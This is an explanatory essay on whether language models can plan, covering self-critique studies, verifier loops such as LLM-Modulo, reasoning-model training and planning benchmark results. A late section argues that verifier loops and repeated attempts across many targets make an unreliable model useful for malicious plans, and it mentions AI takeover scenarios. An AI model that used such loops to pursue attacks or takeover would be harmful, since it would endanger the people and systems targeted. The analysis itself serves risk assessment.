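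Huang and colleagues also tested a method in which three copies of a model debate an answer. Two rounds of debate produced nine responses and scored 83.0%. Taking the most common of nine independent answers scored 88.2%, so the benefit seems to come from having several attempts, not from the criticism. Another study had reported that self-correction helped a model write a text using every word on a list, but the original instructions didn't make clear that all the words were required. When Huang and colleagues said so at the start, the model's first attempts beat the earlier corrected ones, and self-correction made them worse.

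They limit their conclusion to reasoning. They accept that models can often judge whether a reply is offensive or has the right style, and revise it. *Large Language Models have Intrinsic Self-Correction Ability* (2024) argued for the opposite view about reasoning.

### Separating the guesser, the checker and the critic

School mathematics is not an ideal test of self-correction, because GPT-4 already got almost everything right and may have seen the questions during training. In *On the Self-Verification Limitations of Large Language Models*, Stechly, Valmeekam and Kambhampati (2024) chose three harder types of task for which a simple program can check any answer. In the Game of 24, the player must combine four numbers with basic arithmetic to make 24. If the numbers are 1, 1, 4 and 6, one answer is 6 × 4 × 1 × 1. GPT-4 offered 6 ÷ (1 ÷ 4), which makes 24 but leaves out one of the 1s. In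 graph colouring, the task is to colour a set of points so that no two points joined by a line share a colour. The third type was planning, with problems from Blocksworld and Mystery Blocksworld.

GPT-4 first proposed an answer, then checked it in response to a separate prompt. If it accepted the answer, the process stopped. Otherwise, its criticism and all the earlier attempts went into the next prompt, for up to 15 rounds. The researchers ran this loop on 100 problems of each kind. They also tested GPT-4 as a checker on prepared answers, some right and some wrong.

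| Task | Solved with one guess | Solved with self-critique | Wrong answers GPT-4 accepted | Right answers GPT-4 rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Game of 24 | 5% | 3% | 10% | 21% |
| Graph colouring | 16% | 2% | 7% | 96% |
| Blocksworld | 40% | 55% | 19% | 15% |
| Mystery Blocksworld | 4% | 0% | 0.5% | 97% |

Self-critique did worse than a single guess on three of the four sets of problems. But each set had only 100 problems, so a fall from 5 to 3 or from 4 to 0 could easily be chance. Only graph colouring showed a clear drop, and Blocksworld showed a gain of similar size. "Often did worse" is a fair summary, but it leaves out that the best result came in the domain with the most familiar words.

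The last two columns of the table explain much of this. In graph colouring, GPT-4 rejected nearly every right answer, so even when it found a solution, it usually rejected it and kept going. Its overall accuracy as a checker was 72%, lower than the 76% it would have scored by rejecting every one of the same answers. In the terms used earlier, GPT-4 was neither sound nor complete, and it barely worked as a checker in graph colouring and Mystery Blocksworld.

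Even when GPT-4 rightly rejected an answer, its reasons were often wrong. In one example, it coloured a graph with 14 points and wrongly gave the same colour to both ends of three lines. When it checked its answer, it named one of these lines, missed the other two and objected to a line that didn't exist. In Blocksworld, it rejected 70 of 100 plans that contained an impossible move, but correctly identified the fault in only 8. It also rejected all 100 plans made of random moves, but accepted 17 of the 45 faulty plans that it had written itself. A model's own mistakes may be harder for it to catch because they look like the plans it would write.

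To find out whether GPT-4 could use good criticism, the researchers replaced it as the checker with a sound program, which raised the success rate on every task. They then varied how much detail the program gave about errors. In graph colouring, GPT-4 solved 38% of the problems when told only that its answer was wrong, 37% when told the first error and 34% when told all of them. Stechly and colleagues conclude that the content of the criticism made very little difference. This doesn't fit their Blocksworld results, where naming the first error raised the score from 60% to 87%. GPT-4 apparently could use criticism of its Blocksworld plans when the criticism was correct.

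### Is checking easier than solving?

Hopes for self-correction draw on a standard idea in computer science. Graph colouring belongs to a class of problems called NP, where a program can check a proposed solution quickly, though finding one may take a very long time. The 14-point graph has 17 lines and three available colours, so there are 3¹⁴ ways to colour it, or about 4.8 million. Checking one colouring takes only 17 look-ups, one for each line. On this argument, a model that can't find a correct colouring might still be able to tell whether a proposed one is correct.

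Kambhampati's group replies that this argument is about the work an algorithm has to do, and a system that works by approximate retrieval doesn't run an algorithm for either job. It guesses a colouring, then guesses whether the colouring is correct. Checking takes an algorithm less work than solving, but that gives no reason to expect the second guess to be any better. Stechly and colleagues write that a task's complexity "should be largely irrelevant" to how a language model performs.

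One PlanBench result supports the view that language models cannot check their own plans. When GPT-4 only had to follow a list of moves and say where the blocks ended up, it was right for 32% of the lists, slightly below the 34% of problems for which it found a plan. The task is harder than it sounds because the whole final position had to be correct, but a short program could do it without error.

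GPT-4's 59% for judging plans is hard to compare with the score for finding them, because a guessed "yes" or "no" will often be right, whereas a guessed six-move plan almost never will be. The 59% is therefore weaker evidence for the other side than it seems.

The Game of 24 is a better test of the reply. GPT-4 was much better at checking answers than at solving the puzzles. It solved 5% of the puzzles with one guess and judged 87% of proposed answers correctly, where rejecting every answer would have scored 75%. Given 1,000 correct answers, it calculated that 82% came to 24 but marked only 79% as correct, so it sometimes did the arithmetic correctly and still rejected the answer.

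The researchers then asked GPT-4 to work through each check step by step before giving a verdict, and its accuracy rose to 99%. With GPT-4 still both proposing and checking the solutions, the self-critique loop now solved 32% of the puzzles instead of 3%, close to the 38% it reached with the sound program as the checker. Each check used 17 times as much output. The improvement is what we would expect from the argument from complexity.

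Written checks helped less elsewhere. In graph colouring GPT-4 still rejected 60% of right answers, and the loop solved none of the problems. In Blocksworld the loop solved 53%, about the same as before. One possible reason is the length of the check. An answer in the Game of 24 contains three sums, while the 14-point graph needs 17 look-ups. A model that got each look-up right 98% of the time would get all 17 right only about 71% of the time. The researchers didn't measure errors per look-up, so this is a guess, but it would explain why a check that is easy in theory can still be hard for a model.

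Complexity theory is also of little use for puzzles this small, because it describes how the work grows as problems get larger. The Game of 24 always has four numbers, and the Blocksworld problems stop at five blocks. The difficulty of a check clearly affects how well a model performs it, especially when the model can write out its working, though Kambhampati's group is right that the theory doesn't guarantee that a model can check its own answers. The reply fits a model that must give its verdict at once much better than one that writes first.

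### Why the results did not settle the matter for later models

The experiments mostly tested models as companies had released them, so they could not show what would happen if a company trained a model to solve problems of this kind. There were already hints that training mattered. Fine-tuning had raised GPT-3's score from 1% to 20%. In *ACPBench* (2024), another set of planning tests, a small model with 8 billion parameters performed on a par with much larger ones after fine-tuning on the tests' tasks.

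Scores on the plain problems rose quickly, from 1% for GPT-3 to 63% for LLaMA 3.1, but no model had reached 5% on the disguised problems with the standard prompts. In September 2024, OpenAI's first reasoning model, o1-preview, solved 53% of the disguised problems, although the earlier scores gave reason to expect that the next model would fail too.

The self-critique experiments also could not show whether training would make models better at checking. Stechly and colleagues tested only GPT-4, and the gain from writing out the working in the Game of 24 came from a change in the prompt alone. A company could train a model to write such checks before every answer, but none of these experiments tested one.

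Kambhampati's group described the new models differently. *Planning in Strawberry Fields* (2024) calls earlier language models approximate retrievers, but describes o1 as apparently trained to be an "approximate reasoner", though still a fallible one. Applying the 12% figure to agents built on later models therefore assumes that the new training changed nothing important, which the group that produced the figure did not believe.

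## What does an outside checker add?

GPT-4 did better when a sound program checked its answers, and LLM-Modulo, the design that Kambhampati's group recommends, takes advantage of this. The language model only has to make guesses, and other programs decide which guess the system outputs.

### Guess, test, try again

The loop that Kambhampati and colleagues propose runs as follows:

1. The model reads the problem and writes a candidate plan.
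2. Translation modules, which can use the language model too, rewrite the plan in the notation that each checker needs.
3. A bank of checkers, or "critics", tests the plan. Hard critics test correctness, such as whether each action is possible, whether the times fit and whether a piece of code passes its tests. Soft critics judge style or the user's preferences, and may themselves be language models.
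4. If every hard critic accepts the plan, the loop releases it and stops.
5. Otherwise, a controller program turns the objections into a new prompt, and the model guesses again.

Suppose the model generates the faulty plan for the three-block problem, putting A on B too early. VAL stops at the fifth move, "pick up B", and the controller sends the model feedback that A is in the way. If the next plan builds the tower from the bottom up, VAL accepts it and the loop ends.

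If the hard critics are sound, the loop never outputs a wrong plan, however bad the model is. VAL would reject every faulty plan even from a model that chose moves at random, though such a model would almost never produce a working one.

However, the loop may not release any plan. In the group's tests, a loop with VAL as the critic solved 82% of Blocksworld problems and 70% of Logistics problems within 15 rounds. It solved only about 10% in Mystery Blocksworld because the model rarely came up with a plausible plan under the strange names.

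The guarantee is also only as good as the critics. Meir, Keidar and colleagues (2026), in *More Bang for the Buck*, describe a Python function that should report whether any two numbers in a list are close together. The model's version compares only neighbouring numbers. It passes three tests and fails the fourth, in which the two close numbers aren't next to each other. If the programmer had written only the first three tests, the loop would have released the faulty function.

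Kambhampati and colleagues accept that a conventional planner can use orders of magnitude less computation than a language model on problems it can solve, such as stacking blocks. Their loop is meant for problems that don't fit a planner's notation. They mention NASA's missions, where people and programs each check a plan from their own perspective and declare that they have no objection. Computer programming is similar, because no ready-made solver turns a description of a program into the program.

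### How far repeated guessing goes

Suppose that a model has the same probability p of solving a problem on every guess, and that the guesses are independent. Each guess fails with probability 1 − p, so all k guesses fail with probability (1 − p)ᵏ. The probability that at least one of them succeeds is therefore

1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

A model that is right 30% of the time has a 99.5% chance of being right at least once in 15 independent guesses. If a verifier can recognise the right guess, the model and verifier together will nearly always succeed. The verifier helps less when the model is right only 1% of the time, because 15 guesses then succeed only 14% of the time and it takes about 300 to reach 95%, and it doesn't help at all if the model can never produce the right answer.

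Stechly and colleagues sent GPT-4 the same prompt up to 15 or 25 times, with no feedback or record of its earlier attempts, and used a sound program to pick out any right answer. The table compares their results with those from 15 rounds in which the program named the first error in each answer, and with the formula's predictions, which I calculated as if all problems of the same kind were equally hard.

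| Task | One guess | Formula for 15 guesses | 15 guesses | 25 guesses | 15 rounds with criticism |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Game of 24 | 5% | 54% | 28% | 42% | 38% |
| Graph colouring | 16% | 93% | 40% | 44% | 37% |
| Blocksworld | 40% | over 99% | 68% | 72% | 87% |
| Mystery Blocksworld | 4% | 46% | 9% | 14% | 8% |

Criticism clearly beat 25 plain guesses only in Blocksworld. Plain guesses also take less compute, because a prompt that includes every past failure gets longer each round. Stechly and colleagues conclude that most of the benefit comes from having enough guesses and a sound verifier, and see the language model mainly as a source of ideas.

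The results still fall far short of what the formula predicts, probably because some problems are much harder for the model than others. Suppose each guess by GPT-4 had an 80% chance of being right on half of the Blocksworld problems and no chance on the rest. It would solve 40% of the problems with one guess, which matches its actual result, but only about half with 15 guesses. The guesses are correlated because, if the first one fails, the problem is probably a hard one and the next guess will probably fail too.

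In *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) found this pattern in the attempts of a family of small models at 128 mathematics problems. The results on each problem followed the formula, but the average over all the problems improved much more slowly, because the models had only a tiny chance of solving a few of them. For example, if the chances of success are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the share of problems still unsolved after k guesses is 1/(k + 1). After 15 guesses that is about 6%, whereas applying the formula to the average chance of one half gives 0.003%.

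It follows that someone with a limited budget should try every problem once, drop the solved ones and repeat with the rest, rather than keep working on one problem until it is solved. Meir and colleagues prove that this solves the most problems for a given number of independent attempts, whatever the mix of easy and hard ones.

The model's guesses also need to vary. In *Learning and Leveraging Verifiers to Improve Planning Capabilities of Pre-trained Language Models*, Arora and Kambhampati (2023) tested GPT-2, a small early model, at different temperatures. Temperature controls how often a model picks less probable words. At low temperatures, GPT-2's plans were too similar, and at high ones, too many contained illegal moves. It solved the most Blocksworld problems at a temperature in between.

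Without a good verifier, extra guesses help much less. When Stechly and colleagues took the most common of 15 answers, GPT-4 did about as well as with one guess. *Large Language Monkeys* (2024) reports a similar limit. With enough samples, a model solved over 95% of the problems in a test at least once, but voting and learned scoring models stopped getting better at picking out the right answers before 100 samples. For some problems, 1% of samples or fewer were right.

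A verifier that makes few mistakes can still accept mostly wrong answers when right ones are this rare. Suppose that 1% of guesses are right, and that the verifier accepts all of them along with 5% of the wrong ones. Out of 1,000 guesses, it accepts 10 right answers and about 50 wrong ones, so about five out of six accepted answers are wrong.

A fallible verifier can still be useful when right answers are more common. Arora and Kambhampati also trained a copy of GPT-2 to judge whether a move is legal. Its examples of legal moves were steps from successful plans, and its examples of illegal moves were positions paired with random moves, most of which are impossible there. With up to 25 tries, the model alone solved 37.5% of 200 Blocksworld problems, and 52.5% of its plans contained an illegal move. With the trained checker it solved 65.5%, and only 5% of its plans contained an illegal move.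 The checker was itself a language model and came with no guarantees. GPT-4's poor checking in the self-critique experiments may therefore have been due as much to a lack of training for the task as to a lack of ability.

### Planning trips and meetings

Blocksworld has few practical uses, so Gundawar, Valmeekam and colleagues (2024), in *Robust Planning with Compound LLM Architectures*, tested the loop on scheduling. In TravelPlanner, the model writes an itinerary with flights, meals and rooms that fits a budget and other rules. In the other three tests, from a set called Natural Plan, the model plans a route through several cities, plans a day to meet as many friends as possible, and finds a time when everyone is free. The loop ran for up to 10 rounds. Each cell shows the result for a single answer, followed by the result for the loop.

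| Model | TravelPlanner | Trip planning | Meeting planning | Calendar scheduling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 3% → 15% | 6% → 12% | 33% → 52% | 37% → 62% |
| GPT-4o | 8% → 24% | 3% → 40% | 49% → 60% | 56% → 83% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 4% → 25% | 39% → 47% | 57% → 70% | 73% → 89% |

Every model improved on every test. Popular prompting methods helped GPT-4o mini far less on TravelPlanner. It scored 2.2% when asked to reason step by step and 0% with a method that alternates reasoning with actions. These models are all from 2024 and none is a reasoning model, though a reasoning model can be used in the same loop.

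Part of the largest gain, GPT-4o's on trip planning, may have come from better formatting. With only one try, GPT-4o surprisingly did worse than the smaller GPT-4o mini, and the first critic in the loop checks only whether a program can read the answer.

The loop still failed on most TravelPlanner problems. People can solve all of them, but even the best model got an accepted itinerary for only a quarter. On the 200 hardest trips, which visit ten cities, GPT-4o solved six with the loop and none without it. Getting no itinerary is better than getting an impossible one, but the traveller still has to plan the trip.

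Gundawar and colleagues then changed parts of the loop. Naming a clash helped GPT-4o mini more than just saying that a meeting time didn't work, but naming one clash worked as well as naming them all. Asking it for several solutions at once raised its calendar score after 10 rounds from 62% to 87%. On TravelPlanner, the researchers deleted options that the critics had already ruled out, such as a flat with a seven-night minimum for a five-night stay. This left GPT-4o with fewer wrong options to guess and raised its score from 21% to 36%.

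### Letting a planner do the search

A model can also leave the search to a conventional program and write only the input that program needs. *SokoBench* (2026) did this with Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto marked squares. People wrote and checked the file of rules, and the model wrote a second file describing one puzzle, including where the boxes stood and where they had to go. A program checked whether the model's file was well formed and returned the result to the model, and a planner such as Fast Downward found the solution.

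*SokoBench* calls this set-up LLM-Modulo, but it differs from the loop of Kambhampati and colleagues, who criticize the use of language models as "glorified translators" for solvers, which can handle only what their notation can express. The set-up also has fewer ways to catch the model's mistakes. If the model puts a box on the wrong square, the file is still well formed, and the planner solves a different puzzle from the one intended.

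In *LeanPlan*, Pereira, Corrêa and colleagues (2026) gave a model the harder task of writing a heuristic for finding the shortest possible plans. Planners usually find these plans with A* search, which explores positions in order of the number of moves made so far plus an estimate of the number still needed. The heuristic is the function that makes this estimate. If it never overestimates, the plan that A* returns is always as short as possible.

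One of the 13 domains in the study has a lift that takes passengers to their floors. The heuristic counts two actions for each waiting passenger (getting in and getting out), one for each passenger already in the lift, and one for each different floor where the lift still has to stop. If the lift is on floor 1 and one person wants to go from floor 2 to floor 5, the estimate is 2 + 0 + 2 = 4. No plan can be shorter, because the passenger has to get in and out and the lift has to move twice.

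Testing can't show that a heuristic never overestimates, because the heuristic might overestimate on a problem larger than any tested. Pereira and colleagues therefore required a proof in Lean, a programming language in which a small program called the kernel checks every step of a proof. GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model from 2026, worked as an agent. It received the rules and some practice problems, wrote a heuristic and a proof, ran both and revised them. When it stopped, another program rechecked the result and rejected any proof that skipped a step or added its own axioms.

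The model produced a useful heuristic and a valid proof in all 13 domains, averaging $17.30 and about 70 minutes per domain. The planner then needed no more help from the model. It solved 348 of 1,170 test problems within five minutes each, compared with 272 for Scorpion, a leading planner. Scorpion still did better in five domains, and much of the gain came from one domain where the new heuristic detected hopeless positions early.

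Three of the domains were new and unpublished before the experiment, so the model can't have copied finished heuristics for them from its training data. The planner solved 67 problems in these domains, while Scorpion solved 51. The model may well have combined familiar techniques, as a human expert would. Since the kernel checks the proof, the planner's users don't need to know whether it did.

### Who supplies the rules?

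Planners, proof checkers and critics all work from a description of the domain that somebody has to write. Kambhampati and colleagues want experts to write this description once for each domain. A language model would suggest actions and preconditions, and the experts would correct them. Users would then fill in whatever their requests left out. After that, the loop between the model and the checkers would run without people.

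Writing the description often takes the most work. *A Systematic Study of Large Language Models for Task and Motion Planning* (2025) used a similar loop for robots, which have to work out both what to do and how to move. The verifier needed a formal definition of every problem. The researchers also let the model write the definition, but they judged the resulting plans against a definition they knew to be correct.

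Scheduling is easier. Gundawar and colleagues took their critics from the code that came with the tests, but also asked GPT-4 Turbo to write some. After small corrections, mostly to syntax, these worked as well as the originals. This is encouraging, but the researchers had existing critics to compare them with. Where none exist, a missing rule would be harder to spot.

Even the existing checks had gaps. The original calendar test compared each answer with a single stored solution, so it rejected some right answers to problems with several solutions, and Gundawar and colleagues had to change it. Their critic for meeting planning tests whether each meeting can happen, but the task is to meet as many friends as possible. By that description, a schedule with a single meeting could pass.

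Even formal proofs depend on an accurate description of the problem. In LeanPlan, the language model's proofs may rest on assumptions, such as that no two blocks sit directly on the same block. A program checks these assumptions before every search and rejects the problem if any of them fails. It rejected three test problems and exposed a mistake in a practice problem from the planning competition, where a tile occupied by a robot was marked as free, so a second robot could drive onto it. But the program can't tell whether the rules match the real world, and Pereira and colleagues warn that an inaccurate model of the domain can still lead to unsafe plans.

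### When the checker already knows the answer

Clever Hans was a horse that seemed to do arithmetic in shows in Germany in the early 1900s, tapping out answers with its hoof. In 1907, the psychologist Oskar Pfungst showed that the horse was reacting to its questioner, who unknowingly changed posture when the taps reached the right number.

Kambhampati thinks many claims that language models can plan arise because a person is guiding the model. The person asks for a plan, points out mistakes, and stops when the right plan appears. The model is only guessing, and the person can tell which plans are correct, so Kambhampati would give the person the credit and the blame for the result. To judge such a claim, he asks whether a person or a program did the prompting, who certified the final answer, and whether the prompts added knowledge about the problem or only told the model to try again.

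It takes little help to reach the right answer on a multiple-choice test. With four options, anyone who never repeats an answer will be right after at most three rejections. The answer key in the self-correction experiments helped in the same way, since the model stopped as soon as its answer was right.

The same objection doesn't apply to a loop with an automatic verifier. VAL also tells the model when to stop, but it doesn't have the solution. It can check a plan for a problem that nobody has ever solved, whereas a person who steers the model by a known answer can't help when the answer is unknown. The loop's success can fairly be credited to the whole system, though not to the model alone.

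A test overstates what an agent can do by itself if a person's hints helped the model pass, and understates it if the agent will have access to a program that checks its work but was tested without one.

### The same checks work for harmful plans

Where someone can write a checker, a system built around a language model can exceed the model's own limits. Adding a checker raised GPT-4's Blocksworld score from 40% to 68% without any change to the model or the prompt. The low-risk argument assumes that the system shares the model's limits and is safe because of them, so it doesn't apply where a checker makes an unreliable model useful.

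A verifier such as VAL checks whether a plan is correct, whatever its goal. Kambhampati and colleagues saw no obvious harm to society in their proposal "unless of course the plans are aimed at achieving malicious goals". That exception is large, because a guarantee of correctness is as useful for malicious goals as for harmless ones.

The loop is fairly easy to build. The critics for scheduling were short programs that a 2024 model could write with little help. A loop for code is easier still, because programmers already have tests and error messages, although these checks are often incomplete.

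Repeated guessing also works across targets. An attack that succeeds once in a hundred attempts has a 95% chance of succeeding at least once if it is tried once on each of 300 targets and the attempts are independent. An attacker who doesn't care which target they compromise can ignore the hard ones, much as Meir and colleagues recommend ignoring hard problems.

The arithmetic assumes that wrong guesses do no harm. This is nearly true inside the loop, because the critics reject a bad plan before anyone carries it out. But an agent that can test a plan only by trying it may set off an alarm or break something it needs. Some plans can't be checked in advance. Nobody can write down the preconditions and effects of deceiving a government for years, so a model with plans for Baum's takeover catastrophe would have no VAL to check them. The low-risk argument is strongest for harms of this kind,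 and much weaker for harms that mainly require working code.

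## Did reasoning training remove the limit?

A system like LLM-Modulo needs its checker every time someone uses it, while a reasoning model is trained with a checker and then used without one. If the model retains enough of what it gained from the checker, it can do alone what earlier models could do only with help. The low-risk argument assumes that the limit survives further training, and that assumption would then be false.

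### Moving the checker into training

The best-known public example is R1, a reasoning model that the Chinese company DeepSeek released in early 2025. Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Anthropomorphizing Intermediate Tokens as Reasoning/Thinking Traces!*, use it to explain the training loop:

1. The developers collect many problems whose answers a program can check.
2. The model makes several attempts at each problem. An attempt is a stretch of intermediate text followed by an answer.
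3. The program marks each answer right or wrong and ignores the intermediate text.
4. The training software adjusts the model so that attempts with right answers become more probable and attempts with wrong answers less probable.
5. The adjusted model makes new attempts, and the loop starts again.

Suppose a model solves the three-block problem in 2 of 16 attempts. The adjustment makes text like those two attempts more probable, and next time the model might succeed in 5 of 16. If all 16 attempts fail, there is no success to reinforce, so the training can help only if the model already succeeds occasionally. LLM-Modulo has the same weakness, since its verifier can pick out a correct plan only if the model suggests one.

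Kambhampati's group fine-tuned GPT-3 on pairs of Blocksworld problems and solutions. In reasoning training, the data also include the intermediate text, which the model usually writes itself. Nobody needs to know how to solve the problems, as long as a program can check a solution.

Kambhampati and colleagues regard this as LLM-Modulo moved to training time. In the ordinary loop, the verifier's verdict affects only the current problem, but in training each verdict also changes the model a little, which affects its later guesses on other problems. They cite a saying attributed to the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky that intelligence means shifting the "test" part of generate-and-test into the "generate" part. On this reading, training turns reasoning into retrieval, much as a child who works out seven times eight by counting, and has a teacher confirm the answer often enough, eventually remembers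 that it is 56.

This explanation fits the fact that reasoning models improved fastest in mathematics and programming, where programs can check answers. It also suggests that a model will do worse on problems that need many more steps than the problems it trained on. The finished product has no checker, so nothing stops the model from giving a wrong answer.

### How far the first reasoning models got

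Valmeekam and colleagues found that OpenAI's o1-preview solved 97.8% of the 600 plain Blocksworld problems. Kambhampati's group reported in *(How) Do Reasoning Models Reason?* (2025) that R1 solved 97%. On Mystery Blocksworld, o1-preview solved 52.8% and R1 solved 42.6%, whereas no earlier model had reached 5%.

The Mystery names had been public for some time, so o1-preview might have seen them in training. Valmeekam and colleagues therefore made a new version with random strings as names. Earlier models had solved none of these problems, but o1-preview solved 37.3%. *Planning in Strawberry Fields* also reports that o1-preview solved 94% of the plain Logistics problems and 52% of those with random names.

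These are large drops, so names still mattered a lot. But a model that solves a third to a half of the problems without any familiar words can't be relying only on remembered text about blocks and trucks. If it was retrieving something, it must have been something more abstract, such as ways of working through a list of rules.

The new ability was expensive and slow. A hundred problems cost $42.12 with o1-preview and $0.65 with GPT-4o. The average plain problem took o1-preview 40 seconds, while the planner Fast Downward took a fraction of a second. Forty-two cents per problem is a lot for stacking five blocks, but it would hardly deter anyone with a more valuable plan.

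o1-preview also did poorly on larger problems. Valmeekam and colleagues wrote 110 problems with 6 to 20 blocks and shortest solutions of 20 to 40 moves. Even with the names unchanged, o1-preview solved 26, mostly those that needed fewer than 28 moves. This early version seemed to have a cap on its intermediate text, which may have lowered the score. In Sokoban, the box-pushing puzzle, o1-preview solved only 7 of 55 problems. Mistakes are harder to undo in Sokoban than in Blocksworld, because a box pushed into a corner can never come out.

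The researchers also made 100 Blocksworld problems impossible by adding a contradictory condition to the goal, such as requiring C to be on A when A must be on B and B on C. OpenAI's new model recognised 27 of them as impossible. For 19 it returned an empty plan with no explanation, and for the other 54 it wrote out a full plan that couldn't work. With random names it recognised only 16, and it also declared 11.5% of the solvable problems impossible. This was an improvement on earlier models, which had generally recognised none, but an agent that failed at these rates would still start work on most impossible tasks.

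### Adding a verifier as well

A model trained with a checker can still be paired with one afterwards. The researchers ran o1-preview in a loop with a sound verifier for up to ten rounds, and the verifier returned feedback on each failed answer. In the table, the "formula" column gives the success rate predicted by the earlier formula for independent guesses.

| Test | o1-preview alone | Rounds | Formula | With verifier | Cost alone | Cost with verifier |
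|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blocksworld, 20 or more moves | 24% | 7 | 85% | 98% | $52 | $139 |
| Sokoban | 13% | 7 | 61% | 44% | $43 | $203 |
| Graph colouring, 20 points | 64% | 10 | over 99% | 94% | $27 | $56 |
| TravelPlanner | 10% | 10 | 65% | 65% | $68 | $432 |
| Trip planning, 10 cities | 4% | 4 | 15% | 16% | $131 | $535 |

GPT-4's repeated guesses fell far short of the formula's prediction, but o1-preview exceeded it in Blocksworld. Repetition alone can't explain this, because a mix of easy and hard problems only lowers the result. The model must have guessed better after seeing what was wrong with its earlier guesses. The researchers also concluded that the o1 models benefit more from feedback than their predecessors, but they couldn't determine how because OpenAI hides the intermediate text.

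On simpler tasks, a verifier can replace reasoning training. In calendar scheduling, o1-mini, a smaller reasoning model, solved 94% of the problems for $2.70. GPT-4o mini, which had no reasoning training, solved 97% for $2.48 in a loop with a verifier that ran for up to 50 rounds.

### Puzzles that grow

The most widely discussed evidence against reasoning models came from Apple in 2025. *The Illusion of Thinking*, by Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, used four puzzles that could be made harder step by step, including the Tower of Hanoi and a version of Blocksworld. In the Tower of Hanoi, the player moves a stack of discs from one peg to another, one at a time, without putting a larger disc on a smaller one. With n discs this takes at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves, so 3 discs take 7 moves and 10 take 1,023.

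"The Illusion of Thinking" compared DeepSeek's R1 with V3, the model it was built on, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet with and without written reasoning before its answer. On small puzzles, the models without this reasoning did as well or better. The reasoning models were ahead on medium puzzles, and the accuracy of all the models fell to nearly zero on large ones. As the puzzles neared the size at which accuracy collapsed, the reasoning models started to write less, although they were well below their output limits. Giving them the algorithm for the puzzle didn't help.

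The results on the medium puzzles show more about what reasoning training added than the collapse that made headlines. Ordinary models could make as many attempts as fit in the same amount of text as the reasoning models used, and they still solved fewer puzzles. On MATH-500, a common set of mathematics problems, ordinary models nearly caught up under the same conditions. Reasoning training seems sometimes only to reduce the number of attempts a model needs, and sometimes to let it solve problems it would otherwise keep failing.

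Sébastien Bubeck, a researcher at OpenAI, told Quanta Magazine that the Apple results were "wrong" and due to a quirk in the training of models that are now obsolete. He said models from GPT-5.5 onwards don't have the problem and suggested that somebody repeat the tests. Bubeck promotes OpenAI's reasoning models, so his claim isn't enough to settle the question. But the critics Quanta interviewed also accepted that failures of smaller, open models may not carry over to the newest ones. Kambhampati interprets the Apple results as showing the limit of the models' training, which he calls the "inference horizon". He thinks newer models have extended it, though unevenly.

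Output limits can also make a model fail the Tower of Hanoi, whatever its reasoning ability. Shojaee and colleagues let the models write up to 64,000 tokens, and a tower of 15 discs takes 32,767 moves. Listing them all would leave fewer than two tokens per move. Failure on a tower that tall is therefore weak evidence about whether the model knows how to solve it.

### Formal planning tests in 2026

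Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025) ran a much harder test in *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners* and later extended it to models from 2026. They generated 45 new problems in each of eight domains from the 2023 International Planning Competition. The new Blocksworld problems have up to 477 blocks, compared with at most five in PlanBench, and can need more than 1,000 moves. The models received the rules and the problem in PDDL and had to write the whole plan without tools. VAL checked every plan. The conventional planners had 30 minutes and 8 gigabytes of memory for each problem.

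| System | Solved, ordinary names (of 360) | Solved, random names (of 360) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 20 | 0 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 157 | 93 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 161 | 142 |
| GPT-5 | 205 | 152 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 233 | 203 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 245 | 231 |
| LAMA (conventional planner) | 204 | 204 |
| DecStar (conventional planner) | 227 | 227 |
| Scorpion Maidu (conventional planner) | 234 | 234 |

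DecStar and Scorpion Maidu won their tracks in the 2023 competition. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro solved slightly more problems than either of them when the problems used ordinary names, and about as many as Scorpion Maidu when they used random ones. Corrêa and colleagues think training for reasoning probably caused the jump from GPT-4.1 to GPT-5. That seems likely, though the two models differ in other ways too.

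A lead of 11 problems out of 360 is small, and the results varied widely between domains. Gemini 3.1 Pro solved all 45 problems in Spanner, where Scorpion Maidu solved 30, and also did much better in Childsnack. Plans in both domains are repetitive. Gemini was well behind in Rovers and Sokoban. In Miconic, the lift domain, all three planners solved every problem and Gemini solved 36. The test accepted any plan that worked, but conventional planners still have a decisive advantage when the plan has to be as short as possible. They also run on a single processor core and often finish in seconds, whereas R1 needs over 1,000 gigabytes of graphics memory.

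Changing the names in the problems used to make a language model's score collapse, but Gemini 3.1 Pro solved only 14 fewer problems after the change. Recognising the original domains doesn't seem to have helped it much, though someone who thinks the model retrieves could offer that as the explanation. Its intermediate text shows that it often recognised four of the eight domains, identifying Sokoban, for example, from the grid and the pushing. It never recognised the other four. Its score fell by seven in both groups, from 104 to 97 in the domains it recognised and from 141 to 134 in those it didn't.

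The intermediate text also shows that Gemini often solved Blocksworld problems by putting every block on the table and then building the towers from the bottom up. In the three-block problem, this gives our six-step solution, and the conflict between "A on B" and "B on C" never arises. Textbooks and web pages describe this method, so the model may well have learned it there, but a method that works on every Blocksworld problem is an algorithm regardless of its source. The hard part is carrying it out for hundreds of blocks without losing track of one. Gemini 3.1 Pro did this well enough to solve 34 of the 45 problems, while Scorpion Maidu solved 29.

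A conventional planner runs an algorithm, yet its score also falls as problems get bigger, so failure on large problems is weak evidence that a system is only retrieving. But a conventional planner typically fails by running out of time or memory, while a language model can lose track and return an invalid plan.

Results on PlanBench itself are more mixed. *End-to-end PDDL Planning with Hardcoded and Dynamic Agents* (La Malfa, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) reports that Gemini 3 Flash solved 97.0% of Mystery Blocksworld problems on its own, so adding a conventional planner made almost no difference. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 solved only 33.3% on its own and 100% with the planner. Across four sets of PlanBench problems, GPT-5.4 alone averaged about 28%, while the smaller GPT-5 mini averaged 77%. It would be odd for the smaller model to be so much better at planning, and one possible explanation for the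 gap is that GPT-5.4 ran with a setting that produces little intermediate text.

The scoring was also less strict than VAL's. Another language model compared each plan with a stored solution, although a planning problem can have many correct solutions. The figures show that a 2026 model can score very high on Mystery Blocksworld, but they aren't reliable enough to rank the models.

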